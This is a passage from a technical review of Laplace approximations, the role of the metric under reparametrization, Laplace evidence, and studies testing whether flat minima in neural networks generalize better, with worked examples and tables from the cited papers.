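MacKay (1998), in *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, calls MAP estimation and the Laplace estimate "basis-dependent methods" and uses this dependence to improve them. For models whose parameters are probabilities, he shows that it can work better to use unrestricted numbers, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, than the probabilities themselves. Hobbhahn and Hennig (2021), in *Laplace Matching for fast Approximate Inference in Latent Gaussian Models*, extend the idea to many standard distributions and recommend the logarithm or the square root for gamma densities. Sometimes a Laplace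 approximation is impossible without a change of coordinates. The density e^(−θ), for example, is highest at the boundary θ = 0 and its logarithm is a straight line, so there is no curvature from which to fit a Gaussian, whereas in log θ the density has an ordinary peak.

Hennig co-wrote both this paper and the one on reparametrization. The two are compatible, since Kristiadi and colleagues regard deliberately changing coordinates without the matching change of metric as a way of choosing a new metric. Wanting an accurate integral is a good reason to choose a new metric, but someone comparing models should make sure that the choice does not vary between them by accident.

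The fitted Gaussians also differ between coordinates, even when the metric is transformed. In θ, the Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 1, so 16% of its probability falls on negative values, which f excludes. In log θ, with the metric transformed, the Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, and none of its probability falls on negative values of θ. Predictions averaged over the Gaussian can therefore still depend on the coordinates, for much the same reason that the results of finite training steps do.

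### The Laplace evidence

To compare models, Bayesians use the *marginal likelihood* Z, the probability that a model gives to the observed data when one averages over its prior. For a network, this is an integral over all the weights, and the Laplace approximation estimates it as

log Z ≈ log p(D | θ\*) + log p(θ\*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H.

Here D is the data, θ\* the MAP estimate, d the number of parameters and H the Hessian of the negative log of likelihood times prior. The resulting approximation is called the *Laplace evidence*. The first term measures the fit to the data, and the Hessian term lowers the evidence of models that fit only within a narrow range of weights.

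Kristiadi and colleagues reverse the signs of the last two terms, which contradicts the Gaussian integral in their derivation. Code that copies their formula would give sharper minima higher estimates. In the one-parameter example, the correct signs give −1 + 0.919 − 0 = −0.081, so the estimate is e^(−0.081) ≈ 0.922. With the signs reversed, the estimate is 0.147.

Linear maps leave the standard Laplace estimate of the log evidence unchanged if the prior transforms as a density. Under ψ = 3θ, the prior's density falls by a factor of 3 per parameter, which lowers log p(θ\*) by d log 3. The determinant of the Hessian H falls by a factor of 9 per parameter, which raises the term −½ log det H by the same amount. If someone forgets to transform the prior, the log evidence comes out too high by about 1.1 per parameter. A model with 20 parameters would then gain about 11 in log evidence relative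 to a model with 10, enough to reverse many comparisons.

Kristiadi and colleagues instead argue that the Gaussian integral is invariant because its exponent, −½vᵀHv, where v is the displacement from the mode, has the same value in all coordinates. This argument leaves out the volume element. Under ψ = 3θ, the same Gaussian curve is three times as wide, so the area under it triples and the estimate rises from 0.922 to 2.77. Multiplying by the transformed volume element, √det Ĝ = 1/3, brings the estimate back to 0.922.

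The general formula is

Z ≈ q(θ\*)·(2π)^(d/2)/√det E,

where q is the likelihood times the prior per unit of metric volume and θ\* is the mode of q. E is the Hessian operator from the previous section, computed here from −log q. None of the factors depends on the coordinates. The formula holds the volume element at its value at the mode, so it remains an approximation when the metric varies.

### The WeightNorm experiment

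Kristiadi and colleagues also tested the standard evidence on a small network. They drew 150 inputs uniformly between 0 and 8 and set each target to sin x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3. They trained a tanh network with one hidden layer for 1000 passes through the data. They then computed the trained network's evidence before and after rewriting it with WeightNorm.

| Parametrization | Log evidence | Fit term | Remaining terms |
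|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | −212.7 ± 3.4 | −143.4 | −69.3 ± 3.4 |
| WeightNorm | −227.1 ± 3.6 | −143.4 | −83.7 ± 3.6 |

The fit is identical because the network is the same, but the log evidence drops by 14.4. Between two different models, a difference of that size would mean that the data are about 1.8 million times more probable under one than under the other.

The experiment shows that a routine change to the code can distort a model comparison, but it does not isolate the effect of the metric. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that WeightNorm adds parameters. The map therefore has no inverse, and the Jacobian rules do not apply. The extra parameters also change d, the prior term and the determinant together. A cleaner test would use an invertible nonlinear map with the same number of parameters, such as true polar coordinates, which describe the direction by angles. Kristiadi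 and colleagues call the corrected evidence trivially invariant and report no separate measurement of it.

### When the Gaussian includes bad networks

A Laplace approximation can fail badly even without a change of coordinates. If one draws weights from the fitted Gaussian and runs the network with them, the predictions often fit the training data far worse than those of the MAP estimate. Surprisingly, the cruder *linearized Laplace* method works better. It draws weights from the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the MAP estimate.

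*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani, Hennig and colleagues, 2024) traces the failure to directions in which the weights can change without changing the function. Roy and colleagues call such changes "reparameterizations", but Kristiadi and colleagues would call them symmetries, because the weights move while the coordinate system stays the same. Roy and colleagues also use "reparameterization" for changes that preserve the predictions only on a given set of inputs.

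The data do not constrain the weights in these directions, so the Gaussian is as wide there as the prior. But the Gaussian spreads along straight lines, while the set of equivalent networks is usually curved. In the earlier ReLU network θ₂·max(θ₁x, 0), all positive weights with θ₁θ₂ = 1 are equivalent. They form a curve that runs in the direction (1, −1) at the point (1, 1). Moving the weights from there in a straight line to (1.5, 0.5) lowers the output at x = 1 from 1 to 0.75, and moving them to (2, 0) lowers it to 0. The linearized network still outputs 1 at both points.

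Roy and colleagues replace the single draw from a Gaussian with a *diffusion*, a series of small random steps. They recompute the Gauss-Newton matrix at each step and move only in directions that change the predictions on the training data. They compared the three methods using the same prior for each, with a network of 44,000 parameters for the first two datasets and one of 270,000 for CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy.

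| Dataset | Laplace with the real network | Linearized Laplace | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| FMNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Each dataset has ten classes, so the first two results for the real network are close to chance. The failure is milder on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a much narrower prior there to get meaningful samples. In another experiment, they added training data while keeping the number of parameters fixed. This left fewer unconstrained directions, and the underfitting shrank. That result supports their explanation more directly than the accuracies do, because the diffusion differs from the ordinary method in several ways.

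This failure already occurs in the original coordinates, so transforming an identity metric correctly would not prevent it. Roy and colleagues instead use a metric that assigns zero length to changes that do not affect the training predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues exclude such metrics because they have no inverse, but the diffusion avoids this problem by moving only in directions that do affect those predictions. Sampling takes a constant factor longer than with an ordinary Laplace approximation. The diffusion also relies on the full Gauss-Newton matrix, since the diagonal or block-diagonal versions used in common Laplace methods break the invariance.

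## Judging a claim that flat minima generalize better

Researchers usually test this claim by training many networks, measuring the sharpness of each minimum and checking whether the flatter ones do better on unseen data. A reader judging the result can ask which metric the researchers used and why, whether their sharpness measure stays the same under symmetries, how well it predicts generalization, and whether something else could explain the correlation.

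### Which metric, and why?

Transforming the metric makes a flatness measure independent of the coordinates, but the measure still depends on the initial metric. So researchers who defend their measure only as "invariant" haven't explained their main choice, which is the metric.

The Fisher metric is popular, often because it is invariant. Kristiadi and colleagues do not count invariance as a reason to prefer it, just as they do not for natural gradient descent. They acknowledge that it has statistical advantages, but argue that people are freer to choose whichever metric suits the problem if they set invariance aside.

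*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, by Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, gives a better reason, based on Čencov's theorem, for using the Fisher metric. The theorem is that only the Fisher metric (up to a constant factor) gives the same distances between probability distributions whether one uses the full data or a summary that keeps all the information about the parameters. For repeated tosses of a coin, the number of heads is such a summary, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. But the theorem isn't about generalization, and the Fisher metric is singular for many large networks.

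The Fisher matrix F also tends to resemble the Hessian H at a minimum. If the two are equal, F⁻¹H is the identity matrix, so its trace is the number of parameters at every minimum, flat or sharp. *Flatness After All?*, by Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, proves that F and H are equal if the network's errors and uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs and the network is *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

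In practice, researchers approximate the Fisher matrix F. Ahmed and colleagues credit Jang and colleagues with a 2022 Fisher-based sharpness measure that was also used as a penalty during training. Ahmed and colleagues' own measure is the trace of F⁻¹H, which they estimate from the diagonals of F and H, adding a small damping constant to each Fisher entry. They trained small networks by SGD with different batch sizes.

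| Dataset | Batch size | Fisher sharpness | Trace of H | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1658.8 | 76.6% |

These results don't support Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that Fisher sharpness tracks generalization in ways that the ordinary trace does not. Fisher sharpness is about 500 times the trace in every MNIST row and 430 to 480 times in the CIFAR-10 rows, so both measures put the networks in the same order. The ratio would be nearly constant if the damping were much larger than the Fisher entries, because the estimate would then be the ordinary trace divided by the damping constant.

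They also acknowledge that their diagonal estimate is not exactly invariant. It changed when they rescaled a network's layers without changing its function, though much less than the trace did. They attribute this to changes in the gradients, and therefore in the Fisher entries. But each Fisher entry should change by the same factor as the corresponding Hessian entry, which would leave their ratio the same. A more likely cause is the damping constant, which doesn't rescale.

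Their theory does not settle the matter either. They express the probability that SGD ends near a given minimum in terms of F⁻¹H, but note that it depends only on the ordinary Hessian. As printed, their bound on the generalization gap has Fisher sharpness in the denominator, so it shrinks as sharpness grows, but they conclude the opposite from it.

Shoham and colleagues argue that the metric should fit the purpose, and that whether a sharp or a flat minimum is better can also depend on the purpose. Suppose you estimate a length by averaging n measurements whose noise has variance v. The second derivative of the loss (the average negative log-likelihood) is 1/v, and the expected squared error of the estimate is v/n. More precise measurements therefore give both a sharper minimum and a more accurate estimate, so sharp minima are preferable if the aim is to find the true parameters.

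For generalization, they propose the *soft rank*,

tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. This equals the trace of G⁻¹H with G = H + λI as the metric. Each eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes h/(h + λ), which is close to 1 if h is much larger than λ and close to 0 if it is much smaller. The soft rank thus roughly counts the directions in which the data, and not the weight decay, determine the weights. With λ = 0.1, the eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.001 give a soft rank of 1.91. Raising the first eigenvalue to 100 makes the trace nine times as large but adds less than 0.01 to the soft rank.

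For calibrated networks that meet the conditions above, Shoham and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the expected gap between test loss and training loss is at most about the soft rank of F divided by the number of training examples. They tested this on three small architectures and three image datasets, using F in place of the Hessian. They compared measures using Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly.

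| Measure, computed from training data | τ with the generalization gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log determinant of F/λ + I | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, using only the diagonal of F | 0.68 |
| Trace of F | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue of F | 0.08 |

A τ of 0.84 means that the soft rank ordered about 92% of the pairs correctly.

### Does the measure survive symmetries?

A coordinate-independent measure can still give different values for two weight settings that compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument is about this case. The earlier two-weight ReLU network has the loss L(a, b) = (ab − 1)² for positive weights, and every pair with ab = 1 gives the same function. At these minima the Hessian has diagonal entries 2b² and 2a², so its trace is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and 8.5 at (2, ½).

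As with the earlier move to (0.1, 10), tracking the identity metric doesn't help, because it stays the same at both points. The metric behind the adaptive Hessian in an earlier section, G = diag(1/a², 1/b²), does help. Multiplying the Hessian by its inverse gives the trace

a²·2b² + b²·2a² = 4a²b²,

which is 4 at both points. The symmetry that takes (1, 1) to (2, ½) turns a step of 0.1 in a into a step of 0.2, and G gives both steps the same length. In general, the measure survives a symmetry if the metric gives every step the same length before and after the move.

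*Adaptive sharpness*, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same idea. It measures how much the loss rises, on average or in the worst case, under perturbations proportional to the size of each weight.

Scaling each weight separately is not enough for transformers, because the symmetry between query and key weights in their attention layers can mix weights as well as rescale them. Suppose the loss is (q·k − 1)², where the query vector q and key vector k have two weights each. If both vectors are (1, 0), the trace of the Hessian is 4. The adaptive trace, which multiplies each diagonal entry by the square of its weight, is also 4. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees leaves q·k and the ordinary trace unchanged, but the adaptive trace falls to 2.

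Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, treat all weight settings connected by these symmetries as a single point. They choose a metric that respects the symmetry and ignore movement along the symmetry directions. They then find the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance along *geodesics*, the straightest paths under the metric. For example, with the metric 1/a² on a single weight a, a geodesic of length 0.1 takes the weight from 1 to e^0.1, or about 1.105, rather than 1.1. For large networks, they approximate the geodesics. Ignoring the paths' curvature altogether gives adaptive sharpness. The same kind of symmetry occurs in low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune language models by adding the product of two small matrices to the original weights.

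Symmetries can also create flatness unrelated to the network's predictions. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has its own rescaling symmetry. A layer of 1000 units therefore has 1000 independent ways to change the weights without changing the function, and the loss is flat along all of them.

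Shoham and colleagues instead answer the rescaling argument by pointing out that the weight decay penalty changes under rescaling. The sum of the squared weights is 2 at (1, 1) but 4.25 at (2, ½), so training with weight decay favors (1, 1). The soft rank also varies much less than the trace. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.976 at (1, 1) and 0.988 at (2, ½), and as λ approaches zero it becomes the ordinary rank, which is 1 at both points. This defense applies only to networks trained with weight decay, and the soft rank is still not exactly invariant.

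### Does an invariant measure predict generalization?

The largest early test had mostly negative results. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured adaptive sharpness, which is invariant under rescaling, in several hundred networks, many of them transformers. They call this property "reparametrization invariance", although in the terms used here rescaling is a symmetry. They compared networks only with others trained on the same data. They looked for a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, and for a weaker pattern in which the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too.

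The first group was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative, so flatter networks did no better and sometimes worse. The second group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, almost all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the best ones, and the flatter models consistently did worse on altered or unusual images. The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

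Some of these networks had not fitted their training data closely, and away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly reflects the slope of the loss instead of its curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. For the convolutional networks, τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first normalized the scale of the networks' outputs. For the transformers, it reached −0.68 without normalization. They concluded that even invariant sharpness is a poor indicator of generalization across modern networks.

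Da Silva and colleagues replied that adaptive sharpness had failed on transformers because it ignores the symmetries of attention. They compared adaptive sharpness with their geodesic measure, using two metrics that respect these symmetries. The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalization gap. A positive value means flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first metric | Geodesic, second metric |
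|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The geodesic measure correlates more strongly than adaptive sharpness in every row, and the two metrics give nearly the same results, so removing the symmetries seems to have revealed a real pattern. But the first two rows contradict the claim that flat minima generalize better. In about 85% of pairs of CLIP models, the sharper model had the smaller gap. Only the BERT models fit the usual claim, and their correlation is modest. With 35 unrelated models, chance alone would give τ a standard deviation of about 0.12. The BERT models also perform almost equally well on their training task, so the measure is ranking small differences.

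A smaller gap between training and test error does not necessarily mean a better model. A network with 20% training error and 28% test error has a smaller gap than one with 10% and 25%, but makes more mistakes on new data. Da Silva and colleagues report correlations with the gap, while Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly report correlations with test error, so the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable.

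The negative sign for the diagonal linear networks can be explained by the choice of sharpness measure and data. These networks predict with a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, with suitable scaling and simplified data, average-case sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. A solution with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than one with (½, ½, ½, ½) by the average-case measure (1 versus 2), but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 versus ½). Da Silva and colleagues used worst-case measures, and 90% of the true coefficients in their experiments were zero, which favors solutions like the first. If the true coefficients were all similar in size, solutions like the second would do better and the sign could reverse.

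Nobody in this exchange has explained the sign of the correlation between sharpness and generalization for the real transformers. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that it depends on the data and say that this limits their measure as a predictive tool. To choose between two networks by sharpness, you would first need to know whether sharper or flatter is better for the task.

Invariance isn't necessary for a strong correlation, either. *Rényi Sharpness* reports a strong correlation between its measure and the generalization gap on the same groups of ImageNet and CLIP models, using only the last layer for CLIP. As an earlier section showed, this measure changes under some linear reparametrizations. A correlation can be real for a fixed set of networks in fixed coordinates, but it doesn't show that the measure would work in other coordinates.

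### Could something else explain the correlation?

Training settings can affect both sharpness and generalization. The learning rate is the clearest example, because high learning rates make sharp minima unstable and so push training towards flatter ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, especially among networks trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

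This can make flatness look good or bad, depending on the task. A high learning rate often helps a network trained from scratch, so flatness correlates with good generalization. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can damage useful features the model learned earlier. The CLIP models fine-tuned with high learning rates did worse on altered and unusual images, which may explain why the flatter models did too.

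Ahmed and colleagues' experiments show both patterns on one dataset. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at four learning rates, once each.

| Learning rate | Fisher sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

Sharpness falls steadily as the learning rate rises, but accuracy peaks at 0.01. Someone who saw only the first two rows would conclude that flat minima generalize better, while someone who saw only the last three would conclude that they generalize worse. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor result at 0.1 to unstable training and argue that their measure is reliable only once training has converged. This restriction is reasonable, but anyone applying it should decide which runs have converged before looking at test accuracy.

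Among the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within groups that used the same data augmentation, but not across groups. A study that keeps augmentation fixed can therefore find a strong correlation that does not help in choosing between networks trained with different augmentation.

The soft-rank results may have a similar problem, because Shoham and colleagues varied the weight decay between runs, and its strength λ is also part of their measure. For a Fisher eigenvalue of 1, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the contribution to the soft rank from 0.91 to 0.5, even if the network stays the same. Stronger weight decay often reduces the generalization gap too. In their results, every measure that includes λ has a τ of at least 0.68, while the trace and the largest eigenvalue, which leave it out, reach only 0.28 and 0.08. They also varied the number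 of training examples, which affects the gap directly. Comparing only runs with the same weight decay and amount of data would show how much the curvature itself contributes. The earlier comparison of SGD with Adam has the same weakness, since the two networks differed in optimizer as well as sharpness.

A more direct approach is to change sharpness on purpose. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) trains a network to keep the loss low throughout a small neighborhood of its weights, and it often improves test accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation, but SAM changes the whole course of training, so the improvement may not come from the flatness of the final minimum. The CIFAR-10 experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues included ordinary training and SAM at two strengths, and the networks with the lowest sharpness did not consistently generalize best.
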